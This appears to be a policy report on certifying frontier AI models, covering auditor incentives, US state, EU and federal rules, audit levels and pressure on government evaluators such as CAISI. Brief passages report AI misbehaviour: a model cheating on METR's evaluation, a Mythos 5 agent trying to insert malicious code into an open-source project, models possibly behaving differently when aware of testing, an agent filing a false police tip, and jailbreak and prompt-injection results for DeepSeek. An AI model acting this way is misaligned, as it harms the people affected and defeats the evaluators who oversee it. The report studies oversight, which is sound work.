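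The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
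- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their emissions, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

A clean audit under that system was almost no evidence that a factory complied with the limit. Out of 100 factories, 59 broke it. If every reported violation was real, the auditors caught seven of those and passed the other 52, along with the 41 that complied. So 56% of the 93 factories that passed were breaking the limit, barely below the 59% rate among all factories.

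Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, the chance that a factory with a clean report was breaking the limit would fall from 56% to about 20%. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. Since the researchers introduced the changes mostly together, the trial does not show how much each one contributed.

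### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The trial is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay the evaluators whose reports will support a certificate. But the 80% figure does not apply to AI evaluation, because Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke and often reported false numbers, whereas AI evaluators often do not know how to measure what matters. Better incentives would not have helped METR decide how to handle GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. There is also no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify their results.

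Evaluators that live on fees would depend less on any single developer if a common fund paid them. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members. If the companies controlled the fund together, though, evaluators would still have reason to keep them happy, so the fund would need managers whom the developers could not replace.

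METR takes no fees, so paying it centrally would do little to change its incentives. But it depends on developers for access, so the equivalent reform would be for an outside body to choose which evaluators get access to a company and guarantee that they can return regardless of what they report. That body would need the power to make developers cooperate, like the power Gujarat's regulator had over factories.

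Random assignment is harder because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Only some can test biological capabilities, and fewer still could study a model's internal workings during training, so a random draw from all of them could give a team a task it cannot do. Drawing from a short list of qualified teams would work better, but if only two teams qualified, each would still expect to be assigned to the same developer often. Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. Including them would lengthen the lists.

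Repeat checks may transfer best. A second team could rerun a sample of automated tests on the same stored version of the model, or re-mark a sample of transcripts without seeing the first team's scores. It would be harder to repeat the work of a specialist who probed the model by hand for three weeks, because another specialist, acting in good faith, might try different things and reach a different result.

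For that kind of work, a certifier could occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted flaw, without telling them, and record which teams find it. This would test the evaluators' skill as well as their honesty, and the certifier could tie part of their pay to the results, as the Gujarat researchers tied pay to accuracy. But each check would take up scarce expert time, and teams that get four days to test a real model have little to spare.

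## Choosing what a certificate attests

An evaluator with good access, secure pay and no ties to the developer can still sign a certificate that the evidence does not support. How much evidence a certificate needs depends on what it covers. For version 3.2, the invented model, there are four main options for what a certificate could cover.

| Type of certificate | Example for version 3.2 | Main evidence |
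|---|---|---|
| Safety | Version 3.2 is acceptably safe for release to the public | A full safety case, and a decision about acceptable risk |
| Test results | An outside team ran these 80 exercises on version 3.2, and the scores stayed below the agreed limit | Test records |
| Process | The developer carried out every assessment that its own safety framework requires | Documents and interviews with staff |
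| Auditor | The team that ran the exercises is competent to run them | Qualifications, repeat checks, trials with planted flaws |

An auditor could correctly certify that a developer fully followed its framework, even if the framework was weak and the model was dangerous.

### What present evaluations can support

Current evaluations cannot support a safety certificate for a highly capable general-purpose model. Too many parts of the safety case depend on judgement, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. UK AISI was referring to this kind of certificate in 2024 when it said the science was too new for certification.

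Evaluations can support a certificate of test results if someone has checked the tests for errors and the certificate records the model version, tools, safeguards and scoring rule. A recent disagreement shows that it is easier to agree on results than on safety. After a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project in July 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each replayed the episode with other models. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that Anthropic's newer models started the attack in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference, but UK AISI thinks it might, because the newer models talk about being evaluated far more often. They could probably agree on a certificate that listed the replays and their outcomes, but not on one that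 called the newer models safer.

A certificate of test results also has to specify what the model was allowed to do. Brinsa describes an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that was told to make up example tasks on random web pages and perform them. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which a spam filter caught. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Brinsa concludes that approval should apply to a particular combination of model, permissions and controls, and should be reconsidered when any of them changes. Under that rule, a certificate for an assistant that drafts emails would lapse if the developer let it send them.

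Process certificates depend much less on evaluations. An auditor can check from records whether the developer ran the tests it promised, without knowing whether those tests measure anything useful. Auditors in other industries have done this kind of work for decades, so it is feasible now.

Certifying auditors is also feasible, within limits. Accreditation bodies already assess testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 by checking that laboratory staff can carry out recognised methods correctly, but AI evaluation has few recognised methods. Testing auditors on models with planted flaws would help, though a team that finds seven in ten planted flaws will still miss some real ones.

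### What the laws and voluntary schemes require

None of the main schemes has anyone certify that a general-purpose model is safe.

| Scheme | What must be shown | By whom | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | That the developer published and followed its own framework | Large developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Large developers | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
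| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | That the developer substantially complied with the law | An independent auditor, every year | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Expertise in assessing AI risks | Auditors that apply to the state | State designation, which no developer has to use |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The auditor's methods and credentials | Auditors | Unregistered auditors may not sell certain audits |
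| EU AI Act | That the developer evaluated its model and reduced serious risks | Developers of the most capable models | Fines, and powers to restrict or recall a model |
| EU code of practice | The same, through more detailed steps | Developers that sign | One way to demonstrate compliance with the Act |
| White House Accord | Internal controls | Companies that signed, and an outside auditor | None |

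The American state laws follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must explain in the framework how they set their thresholds, but the law doesn't set any thresholds or specify a test that a model must pass.

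SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that had not promised outside evaluation in its framework could apparently comply by disclosing that there was none. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it would rarely outweigh the profit from an early release. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

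The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not require an annual independent audit, though older accounts such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) list one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the Act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The state's new AI office can write further rules, so New York may still add requirements.

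### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

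The law gives auditors better terms than evaluators now negotiate for themselves. Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with a summary and a description of any redactions. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and may forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes.

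The auditor does not have to test a model. Suppose a developer's framework requires only automated tests and sets its cyber threshold at the skill of a professional team. If the developer runs those tests and acts on the results, it should pass the audit, even if the model would give an amateur a lot of help.

The audit does cover the developer's claims about risk in one respect, because the auditor checks compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a developer had announced "no significant risk" based on a defective test would have grounds to report it. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect many developers that were wrong, so this check would catch concealment more reliably than honest mistakes.

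### Whether SB 813 protects certified developers

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the successive drafts of California's SB 813, which began as a plan to certify AI models. In the early drafts, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have given its developer an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the victim proves the harm. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

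The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither protection. It makes an audit performed to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can use a good audit to argue that it was careful, and a victim can presumably use a bad one to argue that the developer was careless. The law also does not require developers to hire an auditor.

The bill's subject also changed, from certifying products to recognising auditors, who would mostly examine processes. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. Another draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The signed version defines it as a check on the internal controls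 and processes a developer needs to comply with state law.

Readers can easily miss these changes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, has a summary dated after the signing that still describes a new state commission. The signed text, further down the same page, gives the work to an existing agency instead.

The dropped protections would have changed how much risk a developer was willing to take. In the earlier example, a developer that counted only its own losses would release a model if the chance that it was dangerous was below 17%. If a presumption of reasonable care halved the damages the developer expected to pay, that limit would rise to about 29%. With a complete defence, the developer would have no financial reason to hold back a certified model, apart from its reputation. The limit based on everyone's losses would stay at about 2%.

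### How California recognises auditors

SB 813 requires the state to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state can suspend or terminate a designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or incompetence.

From 2029, a companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. Registration is a much weaker credential than designation. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its name, methods, certifications and a description of up to 500 words. The law requires registered auditors to use competent staff, but does not require the state to check the staff's competence before registering an auditor. The state may investigate after someone reports misconduct.

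AB 1405 is stricter about the audits themselves. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe anything within the scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Under such a rule, SecureBio would have had to list the parts it dropped from its four-day test of GPT-6 Astra. However, AB 1405 requires auditors to give the report only to the company, so the public might never see those limits.

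AB 1405 requires the state to publish a disclaimer that registering an auditor is not an endorsement of that auditor, and SB 813 requires one that the state's criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

### Whether European rules require outside evaluation

Accounts of whether European rules require outside evaluators can conflict because the AI Act and its code of practice differ. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing, so the Act alone does not require developers to use outside evaluators.

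Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must also have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

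Signatories must therefore have their models evaluated by outsiders, with exceptions, but signing is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The second exception could matter a lot, because qualified evaluators are scarce.

Even when outsiders test the model, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge that decision and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than those any American state has taken, but they do not include approving models before release.

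The Act comes closer to product certification for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once the Act's duties for these uses apply, a provider will need to have its system assessed against the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark. For most of these uses, the provider will do the assessment itself.

### Federal schemes in the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors could at most certify a company's process, and the company would face no legal penalty for a bad report.

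The American government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. Classified results can inform officials' decisions, but customers and foreign governments cannot rely on a certificate whose basis they are not allowed to see.

### Grading how thorough an audit was

A reader told only that a model "passed an independent audit" cannot tell how much time or access the auditors had. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would make this clear. At Level 1, auditors have limited time and access, much as outside evaluators do today. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper access and longer scrutiny. At Level 4, auditors would verify the developer's claims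 continuously, using methods that would work even if the developer tried to deceive them. AVERI intends this level to provide the assurance that countries would need for a treaty.

The levels describe how far to trust the auditors' conclusion, whatever it is. A Level 3 audit might find that a developer's safety claims are false, which would be a strong reason to avoid the product. Readers could easily confuse these levels with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, where a higher number means stricter protections for a more dangerous model. A certificate should therefore give the conclusion beside the level, because readers could misinterpret "Level 3" on its own.

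Grading would be most useful to officials who decide what evidence to demand. They might accept a Level 1 audit for an internal tool with few permissions, but such an audit would give almost no support to a claim that a model has never tried to subvert its developer, because the auditors would depend on records that the developer selected.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, supervised by a government agency, that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI in a July essay. By September, CNN had reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Sam Altman has called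 for an American-led forum to set standards, according to a CEPA article by a Google-funded policy fellow.

Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests faster than a legislature could. It could also spread the cost of testing across companies and keep one set of confidential procedures for all of them. That would ease the shortage of qualified evaluators.

FINRA's authority, however, comes from law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel them. An AI body without legal backing could certify test results, but a developer whose model failed could leave the body or release the model anyway. Like a common assessment fund, the body would also need managers whom the developers could not replace. Otherwise the developers might write standards that suit their own methods and are expensive for new competitors to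 meet.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies, and ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, so that evaluation does not become a "checkbox exercise". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would provide some of the missing legal force by requiring leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

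### What industry leaders asked for in October 2026

The remarks cited in Brinsa's article on certification, from the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, support a weaker conclusion than its opening claim that "Everyone wants AI certification". By Brinsa's account, Hassabis called recent incidents with AI agents "early warning shots" and wanted an international standards body eventually. He also wanted a certification process that keeps up with the technology and stays proportionate to the risks "as we see it". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked for sensible and balanced safety law, but Brinsa doesn't quote him calling for certification.

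In his July essay, as quoted by Rubio-Licht, Hassabis calls for "a new approach to testing frontier AI model capabilities". Capability tests could support a certificate of test results, but not one attesting that a model behaves well or that its developer follows its own rules. Neither set of quoted remarks settles which of these three a certificate should cover. Brinsa mainly asks who "we" would be. If developers decide how large the risks are, they also decide how much testing counts as proportionate.

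### The case for certifying now

Advocates of early certification can argue that good tests will not appear until somebody needs them. Developers currently have little reason to pay for a test that might delay a product, and evaluators have little reason to spend a year validating one that nobody has to use. If a certificate required validated tests, both would have a reason to help produce them.

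Car safety offers some support for this. When the European crash-rating programme Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Within months, a Volvo did. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker usually has to build a stronger car to do better in a crash test, whereas a developer might do better on a safety test by training a model that recognises the test.

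The argument about access is stronger. Before GPT-5's release, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed in time. The public was safer because the institute had access to the model, even though it issued no certificate. That access depends on developers' consent. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, for reasons Anthropic has not explained. If the law required developers to have a certificate, they would have to grant access to do business.

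Waiting also has risks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. Like Casper and colleagues, they favour laws that generate evidence, and they also want to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. A few years of audits would show which parts of a framework auditors can check, and would train people to check them.

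### The case against

Critics of early certification fear that people will mistake a certificate of process for a certificate of safety. This has happened with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, until regulators discovered it in 2010. A German certification firm, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, and the implants carried the CE mark, so most patients probably assumed that someone had checked the filling. But in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a firm had no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits.

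With AI, this misunderstanding could lead a buyer to underestimate the danger by more than half. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of developers with safe models pass a process audit, along with 80% of those with dangerous ones. A pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 17%. A buyer who mistook the audit for a capability test that detects 70% of dangerous models would put the chance at 7%.

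Politicians are already encouraging this reading. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, says SB 813 would "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial", but also calls the framework voluntary. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker calling Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails". Those guardrails will be audited, but each developer will design its own.

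Certification can also make weak tests harder to replace. Companies that have paid to pass a test have a reason to defend it, and a regulator that changes it may have to explain why older certificates are still valid. Interpretations of results can also become outdated quickly, as Anthropic's did. According to Brinsa, in July 2026 the company attributed its models' attacks on real organisations mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. It added that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us". A certificate issued in August on the basis of the first interpretation would have had to be withdrawn within weeks.

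Most of these objections apply to the wording and legal effect of a certificate more than to the audits behind it. Illinois can have its annual audits without anyone calling a model safe because it passed. Better tests and guaranteed access, the benefits that advocates expect, do not require a safety certificate either, since a law can demand published test results and process audits under those names. The law should also give the certificate an expiry date and no power to shield a developer from lawsuits, as California eventually decided. Buyers may still read too much into the certificate, but the certifier can make that harder by putting the statement of limits that AB 1405 requires in the same sentence as the result: "The developer followed its own framework, and we did not test the model."

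## Reporting results under pressure from officials and developers

A press office that received the certificate "The developer followed its own framework, and we did not test the model" could quote only the first six words. They would be accurate, and most readers would take them to mean more than they do. Developers and officials repeat evaluators' conclusions for purposes of their own, such as selling a product or calming the public, and a finding can change a little each time. For version 3.2, the invented model, it might go like this:

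| Speaker | Statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | "Non-experts using version 3.2 scored below apprentices on 80 exercises. We did not test deception or industrial control software." | |
| Developer's system card | "Version 3.2 stayed below our cyber threshold in outside testing." | The untested areas have disappeared |
| Developer's press release | "Independent experts found no significant cyber risk." | A test result has become a claim about risk |
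| Minister | "Independent experts have confirmed that this model is safe." | Cyber risk has become all risk, and finding no problem has become proof that none exists |

Each of these speakers could honestly believe they were summarising the previous statement, and only someone who went back to the evaluators' report would notice how little it covered.

### Five ways a conclusion outruns its evidence

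| What goes wrong | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| A summary drops the evaluators' qualifications | Whether the limits stated in the full report also appear in the summary |
| Someone restates a narrow result as a general one | Which versions, tasks and settings the evaluators tested, and whether the claim goes beyond them |
| Someone reverses the burden of proof | What result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone wrote it down before the test |
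| Unwelcome reports appear late or never | Which tests took place, and which of them led to a published report |
| Officials or developers replace the evaluators | When the evaluators left, what they had just found, and what reason anyone gave |

A missing report can be informative, depending on why it is missing. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous and tests catch 70% of those, so 14% of reports contain bad news. If an agency stops publishing reports entirely, an unpublished report still has a 14% chance of containing bad news. If the agency publishes 90% of its clean reports but only 30% of the bad ones, about 53% of the unpublished reports contain bad news. Readers who know a test took place should then worry if no report appears, which is another reason to announce evaluations in advance.

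Replacements are harder to interpret because people leave jobs for many reasons. Sometimes the connection is plain, as when President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025, hours after her agency published a weak jobs report. He claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. When nobody gives a reason, readers can note the timing, but it doesn't prove a connection.

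### The Southwood report and British beef

In 1988 the British government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise it on BSE (mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease spreading among cattle. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. They immediately added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

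They were optimistic largely because sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for about two centuries, and nobody had found that it harmed people. This reasoning, like an argument from proxy tasks, works only if the new danger behaves like the familiar one.

Ministers and officials cited the report for years as scientific proof that beef was safe to eat. The BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, found in 2000 that they had treated a provisional opinion as a certainty. They left the warning out of their public statements and kept citing the opinion after the evidence changed. In May 1990 vets announced that a cat had developed a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably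 infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

The Inquiry did not find that the government had lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and feared that the public would overreact. But knowing that danger is "most unlikely" is not enough to make a decision, because an official also needs to weigh how bad each possible error would be. Under the cost-of-error rule, even a 1% chance of danger is too high if wrongly declaring beef safe would be more than 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it.

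In November 1989 the government banned the most dangerous cattle organs from human food, which went further than Southwood's group had recommended, but officials played down the ban's importance. The Inquiry criticised them for this, because slaughterhouses that heard beef was safe anyway had less reason to follow the rules carefully.

### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after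 launch, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described the meeting to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster. He said that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not.

This reversal of the burden of proof can change the outcome even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a launch normally requires evidence that the chance of disaster is below 1%. If objectors must instead show that it is above 95%, every launch with a risk between those figures will go ahead.

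The engineers also had only a few hours, and they did not present their best evidence. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at 24°C as well as at 12°C, so the link with cold looked weak. The Commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches at 17°C or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 19°C or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

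An AI evaluator with four days to test a model is in a similar position if the developer intends to release the model unless the evaluator proves it dangerous. The short test then favours the developer because it leaves less time to find that proof.

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had repeated the mistake of demanding that engineers prove a situation was unsafe. NASA has since given engineers a formal way to record a dissenting opinion and take it to more senior officials.

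### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Burns had hardly had time to produce a result that officials could object to, so his removal looks more like a dispute over loyalty than punishment for a finding.

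His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, who oversees NIST, took over temporarily. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order created a classified benchmarking process, which the Republican senator Ted Budd describes in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency run the process, and the NSA's director decides when to share its assessments with developers and researchers. About a week after the signing, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI continued to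 test models and advise other agencies. White House officials had already told CAISI to take down an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

The administration's main reason for the halt was national security. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had come to believe that security officials should have more say over testing because some models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House did not defend the halt in detail. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda, and that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation.

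There is a case for some secrecy, since a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. Budd accepted the security concerns but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". CAISI could publish its conclusion and withhold the methods. A complete halt to publication also withholds findings that would not help attackers, such as a model's scores on mathematics problems.

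The halt had at least one exception, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The report is dated 8 July but cites a company valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it well after officials ordered the halt. If officials allowed reports on Chinese models and blocked those on American ones, the public would get a lopsided picture even if every published report were accurate. One report is not enough to show that officials follow such a rule, and the administration does not appear to have explained the exception.

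The government's new testing process is not much more open. In August, MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the administration had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but had not published the framework's contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to release key documents about it, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for information.

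In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the White House had recently begun informally supervising the centre's officials, who had been asked to report to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

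### Whether closeness to the president could help

Some people told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's newest models before the government suspended them in June, but Transformer reports that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He pointed out that people with the necessary skills can earn much more in private companies.

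An evaluator can be close to the head of government and still publish results that embarrass developers. UK AISI has continued to do so while its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The informality of the American arrangement is more worrying, because a request to change a report may leave no record if it is made in an informal conversation, whereas a request from an official with a formal role may leave one that Congress can demand.

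OpenAI also defended CAISI and called for it to have more resources. This is some evidence that the centre does competent work, but OpenAI has an interest in who tests its models. Analysts told the Journal that security officials might slow the release of models they considered risky, so a developer may prefer the tester it already knows.

### Whether anyone has altered a finding

Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Officials ordered CAISI to stop publishing, which is good evidence of muting, but neither the Associated Press nor the other reporting on CAISI gives an example of an altered finding. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an official or a developer demanding that an evaluator call a model safe.

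This absence is some evidence that no conclusion was rewritten. People close to CAISI told reporters about a deleted web page and an internal quarrel over who controls testing, so they might well have told them about that too. But officials now do more of the work in secret, where leaks are rarer and riskier. Someone who has seen one director leave after four days and another after three months may also feel pressure to soften a sentence without any instruction from the White House.

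The GLM-5.2 report offers a little reassurance about the staff. CAISI found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that publicly available attacks never hijacked it. The evaluators used "probably" where they were unsure, and reported mixed results for the model's safeguards. An agency that wanted to flatter American companies would have had little reason to publish these findings. However, an official who wants restrictions on Chinese AI might welcome news of a strong Chinese model, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI could resist pressure. It provides no evidence about the unpublished assessments.

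### The DeepSeek evaluation

Officials can also push evaluators to frame their conclusions in terms of rivalry with another country. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

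On the same page, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so its results could not support a claim about French or Canadian models. They also did not show that American models are safe. A customer who heard only that American AI dominates might not realise that the American models had answered about one malicious request in twelve.

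News articles such as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) and the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) also left out some qualifications.

| What NIST's page states | How others put it |
|---|---|
| The best American model won on "almost every benchmark" | American models won in all tests (Tom's Hardware) |
| One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance | American models cost around 35% less to operate (Tom's Hardware) |
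| Lutnick described an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" | The report described Chinese models as "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post) |

The change in the second row began with NIST, which wrote in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American models but gave a figure beneath it for only one American model. In the third row, the newspaper attributed a politician's phrase to the evaluators. The mistake is understandable, because NIST's page also uses the word "adversary" when it lists the tasks that the government has given CAISI.

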